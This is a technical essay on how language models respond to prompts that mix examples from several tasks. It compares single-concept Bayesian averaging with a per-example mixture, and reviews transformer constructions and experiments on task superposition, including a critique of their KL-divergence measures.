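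$$\frac{\int_0^1 \theta \cdot \theta^{12}(1-\theta)^{8}\,d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^{12}(1-\theta)^{8}\,d\theta} = \frac{12+1}{20+2} = \frac{13}{22} \approx 59\%.$$

In general it is $(n_A+1)/(n_A+n_B+2)$, where $n_A$ and $n_B$ count the examples of each task. Adding the noise back barely changes the 59 percent. Cagnetta and Christensen find the same contrast in their topic model, where one predictor is exponential in the counts and the other is linear.

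The next table gives the probability of A's answer for other prompts of 20 examples, with the noise included.

| Examples of A and B | Single-concept averaging | Per-example mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 11 and 9 | 94.8% | 54.5% |
| 12 and 8 | 95.0% | 59.1% |
| 15 and 5 | 95.0% | 72.7% |
| 20 and 0 | 95.0% | 90.7% |

The predictions are close at both ends of the table, and slightly unbalanced prompts separate them best.

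Single-concept averaging can be applied to the country prompt only if we assume noise, meaning that each task sometimes produces another task's answers. Without noise, a prompt that mixes tasks has probability zero under every single task, because nobody naming capitals writes "J" for Japan. Bayes' rule then gives zero divided by zero, so the posterior is undefined. The per-example mixture does not have this problem. With noise, the prediction of single-concept averaging depends on how much noise is assumed.

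Single-concept averaging could look proportional if the assumed noise level were high enough. If a learner assumed that 40 percent of a task's examples look like the other task, 12 examples of A and 8 of B would give A's answer a probability of about 57 percent. But that learner could never give A's answer more than 60 percent, even after a prompt consisting only of A, so testing the model on ordinary single-task prompts can rule out this explanation.

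### Prompts that are balanced, or nearly so

With ten examples of each task, Bayesian averaging and a proportional response both give each task 50 percent, because the two tasks are interchangeable. An even split after such a prompt is therefore not evidence of a proportional response.

Prompts that are balanced only on average are riskier, because a winner-take-all response can look proportional when only the average is reported. If an experimenter picks the task for each of the 20 examples by tossing a fair coin, only 17.6 percent of the prompts will contain exactly ten examples of each task. In the rest, one task leads by at least two examples, and single-concept averaging gives it a posterior of at least 99.7 percent. Half of these prompts favor A and half favor B, so the average over many prompts is still 50 percent.

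Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, call this the fair-coin paradox and use it to help explain why Bayesian methods give implausibly high probabilities to particular evolutionary trees. In their version, the coin is fair but the learner considers only two equally wrong hypotheses, that heads comes up 40 percent of the time or 60 percent. As tosses accumulate, the learner usually becomes almost certain of one of them. The posterior lies between 1 and 99 percent in only 27 percent of data sets after 1,000 tosses, and in fewer than 1 percent after a million.

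Real tasks are also unlikely to be equally noisy. Suppose that examples of A look like B 5 percent of the time, but examples of B look like A only 2 percent of the time. After ten examples of each, the odds in favor of A are

$$\left(\frac{0.95\times 0.05}{0.98\times 0.02}\right)^{10} \approx 7{,}000.$$

A wins because it assigns a higher probability to the ten examples that don't fit it than B assigns to the examples that don't fit B. The same effect occurs in Minka's topmost circle, where a slight advantage grows until it decides the outcome. The per-example mixture still gives about 50 percent. So if a pretrained model splits its probability evenly over many different pairs of tasks, single-concept averaging can explain this only by a series of coincidences.

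### Longer prompts at the same ratio

The first test keeps the mixing ratio fixed and lengthens the prompt. If a fraction $s$ of $N$ examples comes from A, single-concept averaging gives odds of

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{prompt})}{P(B \mid \text{prompt})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times 19^{(2s-1)N}.$$

The log odds change in proportion to $N$, as they do in other theories that assume one task generated the whole prompt, such as the one in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026). As $N$ grows, the probability of A's answer therefore rises more steeply with $s$ and approaches a step function. With 51 examples of A and 49 of B, it is 94.8 percent. The per-example mixture instead gives $(sN+1)/(N+2)$, which is linear in $s$ and approaches the mixing ratio as $N$ grows. It predicts 51 percent for the same prompt.

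Equal priors hide some of the change, because even one more example of one task than the other brings single-concept averaging close to its maximum. A pretrained model likely gives some tasks higher prior probability than others, so the third column below assumes prior odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of B. In every prompt, 60 percent of the examples are from task A.

| Examples | Single-concept, equal priors | Single-concept, B favored 1,000 to 1 | Per-example mixture |
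|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90.5% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| 10 | 94.8% | 28.9% | 58.3% |
| 15 | 95.0% | 83.5% | 58.8% |
| 20 | 95.0% | 94.3% | 59.1% |
| 100 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 59.8% |

If the probability of A's answer rises with prompt length, that is not enough to identify single-concept averaging, because a per-example mixture can also produce a rise when its prior favors B. If that prior counts for as much as eight extra examples of B, the probability of A's answer is 43 percent after 20 examples and 55 percent after 100, and it levels off at 60 percent, the mixing ratio. Under single-concept averaging, the probability rises past the mixing ratio to the ceiling set by the noise.

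Pretrained models may also give evidence less weight than Bayes' rule requires. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, model the log-odds as growing with $N^{1-\alpha}$ instead of $N$, so each example adds less than the one before. With a moderate $\alpha$, the response curve would still steepen as $N$ grows, but more slowly than in the table. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it would hardly steepen, and a single-concept learner could produce a nearly proportional response over much of the range. The test is therefore more convincing when the prompts cover a wide range of lengths and the experimenter has measured $\alpha$ separately on single-task prompts.

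### The order of the examples

In this case, neither method's prediction depends on the order of the examples. Each method multiplies one factor per example, or one factor per example for each value of $\theta$, and the product is the same in any order. Ten examples of A followed by ten of B therefore give the same prediction as the same 20 examples shuffled.

A sequence is exchangeable if its probability does not depend on the order of its items. Blei and colleagues assume that the topics in a document are exchangeable. They cite Bruno de Finetti's theorem that an infinitely exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone had drawn a hidden quantity once and then used it to generate each item independently. The hidden quantity is the task in single-concept averaging and the proportion of tasks in the per-example mixture.

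A reader who sees ten capitals followed by ten first letters will probably conclude that the task has changed. A Bayesian learner can reach that conclusion too if its hypotheses allow for it. Suppose it assumes a 5 percent chance that the task changes between one example and the next. After each example it does two things:

1. It updates the odds on the current task by a factor of 19, in favor of whichever task the example looks like.
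2. It allows for the 5 percent chance of a change before the next example.

After ten examples of A, this learner assigns a probability of about 95 percent to the next example also coming from A. One example of B lowers the probability of A's answer to 49 percent, and a second lowers it to 13 percent. The next table compares this learner with the two methods that ignore order.

| Prompt | Single-concept averaging | Per-example mixture | Task can switch |
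|---|---|---|---|
| Ten of A, then two of B | 95% | 78% | 13% |
| Ten of A, then ten of B | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Ten of each, alternating, B last | 50% | 50% | 23% |

If a model's answers change a lot when the same examples appear in a different order, it is not following either of the first two methods as set out here. But the model may not be a Bayesian learner that tracks changes of task, because it might instead give recent text more influence. Order also affected accuracy in Xie and colleagues' experiments, where no prompt changed task. If the model does track changes of task, two examples of a new task should almost cancel ten of the old one, while shuffling examples within a block of the same task should make little difference.

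The block design can also help distinguish the two order-blind methods if the experimenter queries the model after each new example of B. When the prompt starts with ten examples of A, single-concept averaging gives A's answer a probability of 90.5 percent after the ninth example of B, 50 percent after the tenth and 9.5 percent after the eleventh. Under the per-example mixture, the probability falls from 52 to 48 percent over the same three examples.

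### Feeding the model's answers back

In the third test, the experimenter samples an answer from the model's probabilities, adds it to the prompt as a new example, gives the model a new query and repeats. The model's earlier answers therefore serve as evidence for its later ones.

Under the per-example mixture, this process is a Pólya urn. An urn holds red and black balls. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it and adds another of the same colour, so each red draw makes the next one slightly more likely. The mixture's formula, $(n_A+1)/(n_A+n_B+2)$, is the chance of drawing red from an urn with $n_A+1$ red balls and $n_B+1$ black ones. A prompt with 12 examples of A and 8 of B corresponds to 13 red balls and 9 black.

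It might seem that such an urn must end up almost entirely one colour. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, gives the theorem that describes what happens instead. The share of red balls converges, but to a limit that differs from run to run. If the urn starts with $a$ red and $b$ black balls, the density of the limit $x$ is proportional to

$$x^{a-1}(1-x)^{b-1}.$$

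Each run settles on its own intermediate share because each new ball changes the proportions less than the last one. For 13 and 9 balls, these limiting shares average 59 percent, with a standard deviation of about ten percentage points. The 5 percent noise would alter these figures only slightly.

By contrast, sampling a long series of answers from single-concept averaging is equivalent to drawing one task from the posterior at the start and doing that task throughout, with 5 percent noise. With 12 examples of A and 8 of B, the task drawn is B in only about one run in 130,000. In every other run, 95 percent of the answers follow A.

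Adding sampled answers to the prompt can distinguish the two methods even when the prompt starts out balanced. After ten examples of each task, both methods give A's answer a probability of 50 percent. If the first sampled answer is A's, single-concept averaging gives A's answer a probability of 90.5 percent on the next query, and the per-example mixture gives it 52 percent. In the long run, half of the single-concept runs consist almost entirely of A's answers and half almost entirely of B's. Under the per-example mixture, fewer than one run in 100,000 would end with A above 90 percent.

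The experimenter has to look at individual runs to see this. Both methods satisfy the martingale property, so the probability of A's answer, averaged over all runs, stays at 50 percent however long the runs continue and whether or not they split into two groups.

If the experimenter always takes the most probable answer instead of sampling, even the per-example mixture will follow A every time after a prompt with 12 examples of A and 8 of B.

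Long runs also magnify small departures from exact proportionality. Pemantle describes a variant, Friedman's urn, in which each draw also adds some balls of the other colour. Even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and one of the other, the share eventually approaches one half in every run. If a model instead slightly exaggerates the larger share, each new answer tends to increase the lead, and the run can drift towards one task even though the model never held a posterior over single tasks. The first few answers are therefore better evidence than the final state of a long run, since single-concept averaging predicts a jump of 40 percentage points after the first answer.

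## Proofs that a transformer can compute a weighted combination

The two kinds of averaging predict different answers to the same mixed prompt. Several papers address whether a transformer can carry out either kind by giving a construction, which is a network with all its parameters (internal weights) chosen by hand, and proving what it computes. Such a proof doesn't show whether training would produce these parameters, because training only adjusts them to reduce prediction errors on its data, and very different parameters may reduce those errors equally well.

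The constructions rely on the two parts of a transformer layer. An attention head lets each position in the prompt collect information from earlier positions. It gives every position a score, uses the softmax to convert the scores into positive shares that add up to one, and averages the positions' vectors, weighted by those shares. The softmax gives position $i$ with score $x_i$ the share $e^{x_i}/\sum_j e^{x_j}$. A feed-forward part then transforms the vector at each position separately, often with the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=\max(0,x)$.

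### Running several tasks in parallel

Xiong and colleagues prove that a transformer with seven layers and $K$ attention heads per layer can perform $K$ tasks at once and weight their answers by the examples in the prompt. Every task has its own head in each layer and its own block of coordinates, so the tasks do not interfere with one another. For a task $g$ and a prompt with $N$ examples, the network does the following:

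1. It marks the positions that hold the examples' outputs, which come straight after an equals sign.
2. It applies $g$ to each example's input and moves the result to the position of that example's output.
3. It subtracts the given output from the result and adds up the absolute differences, which gives a distance $z_j$ for example $j$.
4. It turns the distance into an indicator, $\hat\delta(z_j)=\mathrm{ReLU}(1-Cz_j)$, where $C$ is a large constant. The indicator is 1 if the task's answer matches the given one and 0 if the two differ by $1/C$ or more.
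5. An attention head that gives all the output positions equal shares averages the indicators: $p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_j \hat\delta(z_j)$.
6. The network applies $g$ to the query and multiplies the answer by roughly $p$.

(For step 3, the absolute value of a number $x$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The paper prints a minus sign between the two terms, which would give $x$ itself, but this slip is easy to correct.)

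The network must already contain all $K$ tasks, and the examples only identify which of them are in use. Similarly, in Xie and colleagues' theory, the examples only identify a concept from pretraining.

### A prompt with five examples

Suppose that the network contains two tasks, doubling a number and adding ten to it, and receives this prompt:

```
3 = 6
7 = 17
4 = 8
1 = 11
5 = 10
6 =
```

With $C = 1$, the steps above give:

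| Example | Distance from doubling | Indicator | Distance from adding ten | Indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 = 6 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 7 = 17 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 = 8 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 = 11 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 = 10 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.6 | | 0.4 |

The answer "12" should therefore get a weight of 0.6 and "16" a weight of 0.4, which is a proportional response. (Adding the weighted answers as plain numbers would give 13.6, which is wrong for both tasks. To represent a split between two answers, each possible answer needs a coordinate of its own.)

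For the same five examples, with equal priors and 5 percent noise, single-concept averaging gives posterior odds of 19 to 1 in favor of doubling and assigns "12" a probability of 90.5 percent. With 12 examples of doubling and 8 of adding ten, it would be almost certain of doubling. The construction's average would remain 0.6, because it averages the evidence from the examples instead of multiplying it and so depends only on each task's share of the examples.

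The construction also doesn't exactly match a per-example mixture, whose prior would still have some influence after five examples and give doubling a weight of 4/7, or 57 percent. The construction has no prior, and it counts an ambiguous example such as "10 = 20" in full for both tasks, whereas a Bayesian learner would divide the credit between them.

The multiplication in step 6 is only approximate. An attention head computes it by applying the softmax to the two scores $p$ and $1-p$, so the weight is actually

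$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\,1-2p}}.$$

For the five-example prompt, this gives weights of 0.55 and 0.45 instead of 0.6 and 0.4. A task that matches no example still gets a weight of 0.27. The distortion is modest with two tasks, but if the network contained ten tasks and the prompt used two of them, the eight absent tasks would together have about twice the weight of the two present ones. Xiong and colleagues note that a more accurate multiplication is possible. They say they left it out for brevity and because their experiments also showed a sigmoid (S-shaped) response.

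### Attention as Bayesian regression

Zhang and colleagues' derivation of BMA holds for any architecture, so they use a separate construction to argue that attention itself can encode BMA.

The argument covers a special case. Each example pairs an input vector $x_i$ with an output vector $y_i$, and the concept is a matrix $z$ that maps features of the input to the output:

$$y_i = z\,\phi(x_i) + \text{noise}.$$

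The noise and the prior over $z$ are both Gaussian, and one matrix generates the whole prompt. Under these assumptions the average over all concepts has an exact formula. For a query $q$, the mean prediction is

$$Y^\top\big(k(X,X)+\lambda I\big)^{-1}k(X,q),$$

where $X$ and $Y$ contain the examples' inputs and outputs, $k$ measures the similarity of two inputs, and $\lambda$ depends on the amount of noise relative to the spread of the prior. Statisticians know this as kernel ridge regression. It resembles attention in that both form a weighted sum of the examples' outputs and give more weight to inputs that resemble the query. The difference is the inverse matrix, which allows for similarity among the examples themselves, so that ten near-copies of one example do not count as ten separate pieces of evidence.

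Zhang and colleagues define a variant of attention that computes this formula exactly. They state that ordinary softmax attention agrees with the variant, up to a constant factor, as the prompt becomes infinitely long. This agreement requires independent examples, vectors of length one and a Gaussian similarity function.

The claim about ordinary attention seems too strong. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly around a circle and there is no noise. In the long-prompt limit, softmax attention with a similarity width of one shrinks the correct answer to about 45 percent of its length if each output equals its input, and to about 11 percent if each output is the point at twice the input's angle. The regression formula recovers both answers in full, so no single constant relates the two methods. This does not affect the exact result for the variant.

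The special case also shows that single-concept averaging does not always select one of the prompt's tasks. Any matrix is a possible concept, so a blend of two concepts is a concept too. If 60 percent of a long prompt's examples come from one matrix and 40 percent from another, the posterior concentrates on a matrix close to their 60–40 blend. The mean prediction then weights the two tasks roughly by their share of the examples, even though the posterior is calculated as if one concept generated them all. For the doubling and adding-ten tasks, the predicted answer to "6 =" would be close to 13.6, with a single peak there rather than peaks at 12 and 16. The winner-take-all prediction therefore depends on the hypotheses being separate tasks with no blends among them, as capitals, first letters and languages presumably are.

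### From posterior weights to a prediction

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) gives another construction, which starts from a network that has already done part of the computation. One hidden task generates all the tokens in a sequence, and given that task, the next token depends only on the current one. In the paper's simplest example, each task is a biased die and a sequence is repeated rolls of one die.

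They suppose that, at some layer, the network's internal vector at position $t$ is approximately

$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_{k}\beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t}.$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average vector at that position, $\theta_k$ is the task vector for task $k$, and $\nu_{s_t}$ encodes the current token $s_t$. The coefficients $\beta_{t,k}$ are non-negative, add up to one and approximate the posterior probabilities of the tasks. Their theorem says that, under some further conditions, two more transformer blocks and a suitable output layer can then approximate the Bayesian prediction

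$$\sum_k P(s_{t+1}\mid k, s_t)\;P(k \mid s_1,\dots,s_t).$$

The added blocks have to look up what each task predicts after the current token and mix those predictions using the coefficients. Yan and colleagues state that the theorem concerns what a network can express, not how it trains, though they also report that small trained transformers have coefficients close to the posterior.

The theorem takes the posterior as given and does not show how the earlier layers compute it. The last step, looking up and mixing, would work the same way with other coefficients. For mixed prompts, if the earlier layers supplied estimated task proportions instead of a posterior over single tasks, this step would give the prediction of a per-example mixture.

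### Estimating proportions by mirror descent

To compute a per-example mixture, a transformer has to estimate those proportions, and *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) shows how it can. The mixture in the paper is over positions instead of tasks. Each new token depends on just one of the previous $G$ tokens, chosen by a hidden random draw that picks the token $g$ places back (lag $g$) with probability $\lambda_g$. A table $\pi(a,b)$, the same for all sequences, gives the probability that the new token is $b$ when the chosen token is $a$. The proportions $\lambda$ are new for each sequence, so the network can store the table in its parameters but has to infer the proportions from the context.

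This has the structure of latent Dirichlet allocation, with lags in place of topics. The best prediction uses the posterior mean of the proportions. Under a uniform prior, after $n$ tokens whose lags are unknown, this is

$$\hat\lambda_g^{\text{Bayes}} = \frac{1+\mathbb{E}[\text{number of times lag } g \text{ was used}]}{G+n}.$$

If the lags were visible, this would be the same rule as $(n_A+1)/(n_A+n_B+2)$ for two tasks. Because they are hidden, the expectation runs over every possible assignment of lags to tokens. With four lags and 60 tokens there are $4^{60}$ assignments, or about $10^{36}$, so computing the expectation exactly is impractical.

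Mirror descent is a cheaper method that improves an estimate step by step. In the version used here, each step multiplies every proportion by a factor that depends on how much increasing it would raise the log-likelihood $\ell$ of the sequence, and then rescales the proportions to add up to one:

$$\lambda_g^{\text{new}} = \frac{\lambda_g\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,\partial \ell/\partial\lambda_g\big)}{\sum_h \lambda_h\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,\partial \ell/\partial\lambda_h\big)}.$$

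The step size $\eta$ controls how far the estimate moves. Starting from equal proportions, one step gives

$$\hat\lambda_g \propto \exp\Big(\eta\,G\sum_i \gamma_i(g)\Big), \qquad \gamma_i(g)=\frac{\pi(y_{i-g},y_i)}{\sum_h \pi(y_{i-h},y_i)}.$$

The responsibility $\gamma_i(g)$ is the probability that lag $g$ produced token $y_i$, assuming all lags were equally likely beforehand.

Three attention layers with one head each can do this step exactly. The scores in the first layer are logarithms of entries in the table $\pi$, so the softmax turns them into responsibilities. The second layer averages the responsibilities over the sequence. The third multiplies the averages by a number $\beta$ and applies another softmax, which gives the estimated proportions. The output layer uses the table to predict the next token.

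D'Angelo and Flammarion prove that one step matches the posterior mean to first order when $\eta = 1/(G+1)$. Their proof replaces the log-likelihood with a straight-line approximation and applies when there is little evidence. Translating the rule to two tasks with clear examples shows how quickly the match breaks down:

| Examples of A and B | Exact posterior mean | One step with $\eta=1/3$ |
|---|---|---|
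| 1 and 0 | 66.7% | 66.1% |
| 3 and 2 | 57.1% | 66.1% |
| 12 and 8 | 59.1% | 93.5% |

With a fixed step size, one step towards estimating proportions becomes more like a winner-take-all response as the sequence gets longer. Taking smaller steps for longer sequences fixes this. For 12 examples of A and 8 of B, a step size of about 0.046 would reproduce the exact 59.1 percent. D'Angelo and Flammarion derive a safe step size that shrinks in inverse proportion to the length of the sequence. The step size in their transformer shrinks the same way because the second layer takes an average instead of a sum.

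More steps can also help, but only up to a point. Running the method until it converges gives the maximum-likelihood estimate, which predicts worse than the posterior mean. In the paper's experiments, stopping after a few steps came much closer to the Bayesian answer than running to convergence did.

There is also evidence that training finds something similar to this construction. D'Angelo and Flammarion trained three-layer transformers from scratch on sequences of 64 to 1,984 tokens, some with a simplified architecture suited to the proof and others with standard attention layers. Both kinds predicted about as accurately as the hand-built network and had similar attention patterns. The simplified networks' first layer also learned a close approximation to the table $\pi$. Both kinds came close to the exact Bayesian prediction on short sequences and fell short of it on long ones, as one-step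 mirror descent does. Five-layer networks performed about as well as two steps of mirror descent, but D'Angelo and Flammarion do not claim that these networks carry out two steps.

However, the training procedure favored this solution. It scored only the last token of each sequence, so the network needed only one value of $\beta$, and it used squared error instead of the usual loss for language models. A language model's output layer applies a softmax, which would distort probabilities that are already correct. A standard network could avoid this by taking logarithms first, which its feed-forward layers can approximate, but the researchers left those layers out to keep the mechanism easy to identify. The result shows that gradient-based training can find an estimator of proportions when every training sequence is itself a mixture.

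### One multiplier separates the two kinds of averaging

The last step of Xiong and colleagues' construction can produce either kind of response. Multiply its two scores, $p$ and $1-p$, by a number $\beta$ before applying the softmax. With two tasks, the weight on the first becomes

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(2p-1)}}.$$

The original construction has $\beta=1$. Setting $\beta=2$ brings the weight much closer to $p$ when neither task dominates the prompt. For $N$ examples with equal priors and 5 percent noise, setting $\beta = N\log 19$, or about $2.94N$, gives exactly the single-concept posterior. The table shows the weight on the first task when that task supplies 60 percent of the examples.

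| Multiplier $\beta$ | 5 examples | 20 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| 2 | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| $2.94N$ | 95.0% | 99.9992% |

The third row requires the number of examples, which the network can compute from positional information. Nothing else in the design has to change. Since a transformer can express both kinds of averaging, we cannot use a proof of expressivity to determine which kind a trained model uses.

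Training data may not determine the multiplier $\beta$ either. If every training prompt contains a single task and no errors, $p$ is always 1 for the right task and 0 for the other, and any large $\beta$ fits well. On such prompts, the right task gets 99.3 percent of the weight with $\beta=5$ and 99.995 percent with $\beta=10$. But on a prompt with three examples of one task and two of the other, the leading task would get 73 percent with $\beta=5$ and 88 percent with $\beta=10$.

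## Pretrained models given mixed prompts

A transformer can compute either kind of average, so the next step is to look at what trained models do. Xiong and colleagues, whose paper appeared as a preprint in 2024 and at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, gave mixed prompts to three large models: GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B. (The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters.)

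### Equal counts, unequal probabilities

The main experiment used four sets of tasks. Each prompt contained 20 examples of every task in its set, in random order, and the researchers tested 100 prompts per set. In one set, every line adds two numbers, but the answers appear in digits, English, French or Spanish:

```
11+26->37
33+13->quarante-six
...
30+25->fifty-five
91+83->
```

The last line has four correct answers: the digits "174", or the number written out in English ("one hundred and seventy-four"), French ("cent soixante-quatorze") or Spanish ("ciento setenta y cuatro"). For a prompt of this kind, one of the four answers had a probability of 52 percent and the others had 22, 13 and 11 percent, which leaves 2 percent for everything else.

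The four answers share the probability, but not equally. Across the task sets, the models favored particular tasks despite the equal counts and gave almost no probability to some tasks' answers.

Xiong and colleagues describe this behaviour as performing several tasks simultaneously. A model writes only one answer per response, so "simultaneously" means that it assigns sizeable probability to several correct answers in a single calculation. They also see the behaviour as support for the idea that a language model is a superposition of simulators, roughly a weighted mixture of processes that could each have written the text so far. Both kinds of averaging fit this idea, because the weights could apply to the whole prompt or to each line separately.

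Neither kind predicts 52, 22, 13 and 11 percent without extra assumptions. Suppose the addition prompt had 20 examples of each task, as in the main experiment. A per-example mixture with a uniform prior predicts 25 percent for every answer. A prior that favors some tasks would make the shares uneven, but it would have to be strong:

1. The least likely answer has about 11.3 percent of the probability that the four answers share.
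2. Its task has at least 20 examples' worth of evidence, so the prompt and the prior together must be worth at least 20/0.113, or about 177 examples.
3. The prompt supplies 80 of these, which leaves at least 97 for the prior.

Such a prior isn't absurd if the favored answer is the one in digits, because sums in digits are surely far more common in pretraining text than sums in French words. It would also be easy to test, since with 200 examples of each task instead of 20, the favored answer should fall from 52 percent to about 31 percent.

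Single-concept averaging has the opposite problem, which is that the probabilities are too even. The favored answer is only 4.7 times as likely as the least favored one. If each task has 5 percent noise, divided equally among the other three tasks, a single extra example multiplies a task's odds against each rival by 57. The evidence from all 80 examples would therefore have to cancel almost exactly. That could happen once by luck, but it is hard to believe when several models split their probability on different sets of tasks.

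A third explanation is that the models are better at some tasks than at others. Xiong and colleagues compute the probability of an answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If a model gives each token in a six-token answer a probability of 95 percent, the whole answer gets 74 percent, while a one-token answer gets 95 percent. Long answers in words therefore get less probability even if the model weights every task equally. The model also has to calculate the sum correctly before it can write the answer in French.

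An experimenter could correct for this by testing each task alone. Suppose the model gives a task's answer a probability of 5 percent after a mixed prompt and 20 percent after a prompt that contains only that task. The task's weight in the mixed prompt is then roughly 5/20, or 25 percent, and the answer's probability is low because the model lacks skill at the task.

This correction matters most for the tasks that received almost no probability. Suppose a model performs a task well on its own, but gives that task's answer less than 1 percent probability when 20 of the 80 examples in the prompt come from it. A per-example mixture could explain that only with a prior worth more than 1,900 examples, whereas under single-concept averaging a losing task should get almost no probability. If the model can't do the task on its own, the low probability is not evidence for or against averaging.

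### Changing the mixing ratio

Prompts with unequal numbers of examples from each task distinguish the two kinds of averaging better. Xiong and colleagues varied the ratio of two tasks in prompts to a smaller model, Llama-3 8B. In one pair of tasks, each line joins two items with an @ sign, and the answer copies either the first item or the second. In the other pair, the answer translates a two-digit number into German or Italian.

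The probability of each task's answer rose gradually with that task's share of the examples. This relationship was closer to linear than the one the researchers got by blending the two tasks' internal vectors, although they also mention a sigmoid shape.

A per-example mixture predicts that the probability of task A's answer rises gradually with the number of A's examples, whereas single-concept averaging predicts something close to a step. Under single-concept averaging with 60 examples, equal priors and 5 percent noise, the probability should jump from 5 to 95 percent when the number of A's examples goes from 29 to 31.

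A single-concept learner could also produce a gradual curve if it gave each example much less weight. But to give task A a probability of 75 percent after 45 examples of A and 15 of B, it would have to give each example so little weight that A's probability would be only 59 percent after ten examples of A and none of B.

Pretrained models usually recognise a familiar task much sooner. In *The Geometry of Prompting*, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) tested a model on sorting sentences by emotion. The model was more accurate with more than five examples than with a written instruction that listed the possible categories.

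A discount that grows with prompt length, as in the model of Bigelow and colleagues, is harder to rule out, because a learner with this discount could recognise a pure prompt quickly and still respond gradually to a mixed one. Detecting it would require measuring the curve at several prompt lengths.

Averaging over prompts can also make a model appear to divide its probability between two tasks when it doesn't. A model that always repeated the last example's task would produce this effect. If the examples are randomly ordered and 70 percent come from task A, the last one comes from A 70 percent of the time, so the average probability of A's answer would be about 70 percent. Plotting that average against the mixing ratio would give a straight line. The addition prompt shows that real models do divide their probability within a single prompt, but the order of the examples may still account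 for part of an average curve. Plotting each prompt separately would show how much.

### Six tasks and five sizes of the question

Xiong and colleagues also asked how task superposition depends on a model's size. They compared models from the Qwen-1.5 family with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. Each prompt had 60 examples that map a two-digit number to another number, using six tasks. For the query 47, the six correct answers are:

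| Task | Answer |
|---|---|
| Copy the number | 47 |
| Change its sign | −47 |
| Add one | 48 |
| Subtract one | 46 |
| Double it | 94 |
| Square it | 2209 |

The researchers used three mixing ratios, with 100 prompts for each. The first gave every task ten examples. The second gave "add one" 30 examples and the other tasks six each. The third alternated between 15 and five examples per task.

They first counted how many of the six correct answers were among the model's six most likely outputs, and called this number $r$. It rose with model size, except that the 4B model did slightly worse than the 1.8B one at the second ratio.

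But $r$ depends only on the ranking, so it doesn't measure how a model divides its probability among the answers. A model that gave one answer 95 percent and each of the others 1 percent could still score a perfect six. A weak model could also get some credit by guessing numbers close to the query, because 46, 47 and 48 are all correct answers.

The second measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's probabilities and the mixing ratio. It is zero when the two match exactly. Xiong and colleagues report that the divergence was small for the 7B and 14B models, and conclude that larger models match the mixing ratio more closely.

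### How close is a divergence of 1.5?

Jacob Drori disputed this conclusion in a post on the forum LessWrong. He calls a model calibrated if the probability it gives each task's answer is close to that task's share of the examples. For the prompts with ten examples of each task, he puts the best reported divergence at about 1.5, and he argues that models with that divergence are poorly calibrated.

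The size of the mismatch depends on which way round the divergence is. Let $D_i$ be task $i$'s share of the examples and $P_i$ the probability of its answer. Drori uses the first of these formulas, and the preprint prints the second:

$$\mathrm{KL}(D\|P)=\sum_i D_i\log\frac{D_i}{P_i}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(P\|D)=\sum_i P_i\log\frac{P_i}{D_i}.$$

The first formula heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to a task that appears in the prompt. The second mainly penalises it for giving too much to one task. The next table shows both values, calculated with natural logarithms, for some possible responses to the evenly mixed prompt. The first three rows are Drori's examples.

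| Probabilities of the six answers | Drori's formula | Preprint's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Five at 20%, one at 0.001% | 1.47 | 0.18 |
| Three at 33%, three at 0.4% | 1.52 | 0.63 |
| One at 90%, five at 2% | 1.49 | 1.31 |
| One at 95%, five at 1% | 2.05 | 1.51 |

A score of 1.5 under Drori's formula could mean that the model gives one task nearly all of its probability, or that it divides its probability evenly among five tasks and fails at the sixth. The same score is much worse under the preprint's formula, where it means the response is close to pure winner-take-all.

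However, the preprint's formula probably didn't produce the reported values. With six equally common tasks, its value can't exceed $\log 6$, or about 1.79. If the best model scored 1.5, all the others would have to fall between 1.5 and 1.79, which leaves little room for the improvement with size that Xiong and colleagues describe.

The addition prompt, the paper's leading example, has probabilities of 52, 22, 13 and 11 percent and scores about 0.2 by either formula. A score of 1.5 is a poor match even by that standard.

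### Probability on wrong answers

In Drori's examples, the six correct answers share all the probability. In practice, a model also gives some probability to wrong answers, such as 2,109 for the square of 47. Wrong answers make up none of the prompt's examples, so including them in the preprint's formula means dividing by zero, which makes the divergence infinite. Leaving them out without rescaling the other probabilities can make the result negative.

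Drori's formula stays finite, but it counts wrong answers as a failure to match the mixing ratio. Suppose a model gives 78 percent of its probability to wrong answers and divides the rest evenly among the six correct ones. Each correct answer gets 3.7 percent, and the divergence is 1.5, even though the model weighs the tasks in exact proportion and is only bad at arithmetic.

The other two mixing ratios can help tell these possibilities apart. The table below gives the divergence, calculated with Drori's formula, for three hypothetical models.

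| Imaginary model | Ten of each | 30 and five sixes | 15s and fives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a leading task 95%, each other task 1% | 2.05 | 0.83 | 1.81 |
| Proportional, but almost never squares correctly | 1.47 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Proportional, but gives 78% to wrong answers | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.51 |

Xiong and colleagues report that, for each of the larger models, the divergence differed little between the three ratios. This fits the third model best and counts against the first, whose score should improve a lot when one task actually supplies half the examples. But a real model could combine all three faults, and a single number per ratio can't separate them. The six probabilities, together with the model's accuracy on each task alone, would be enough to tell them apart.

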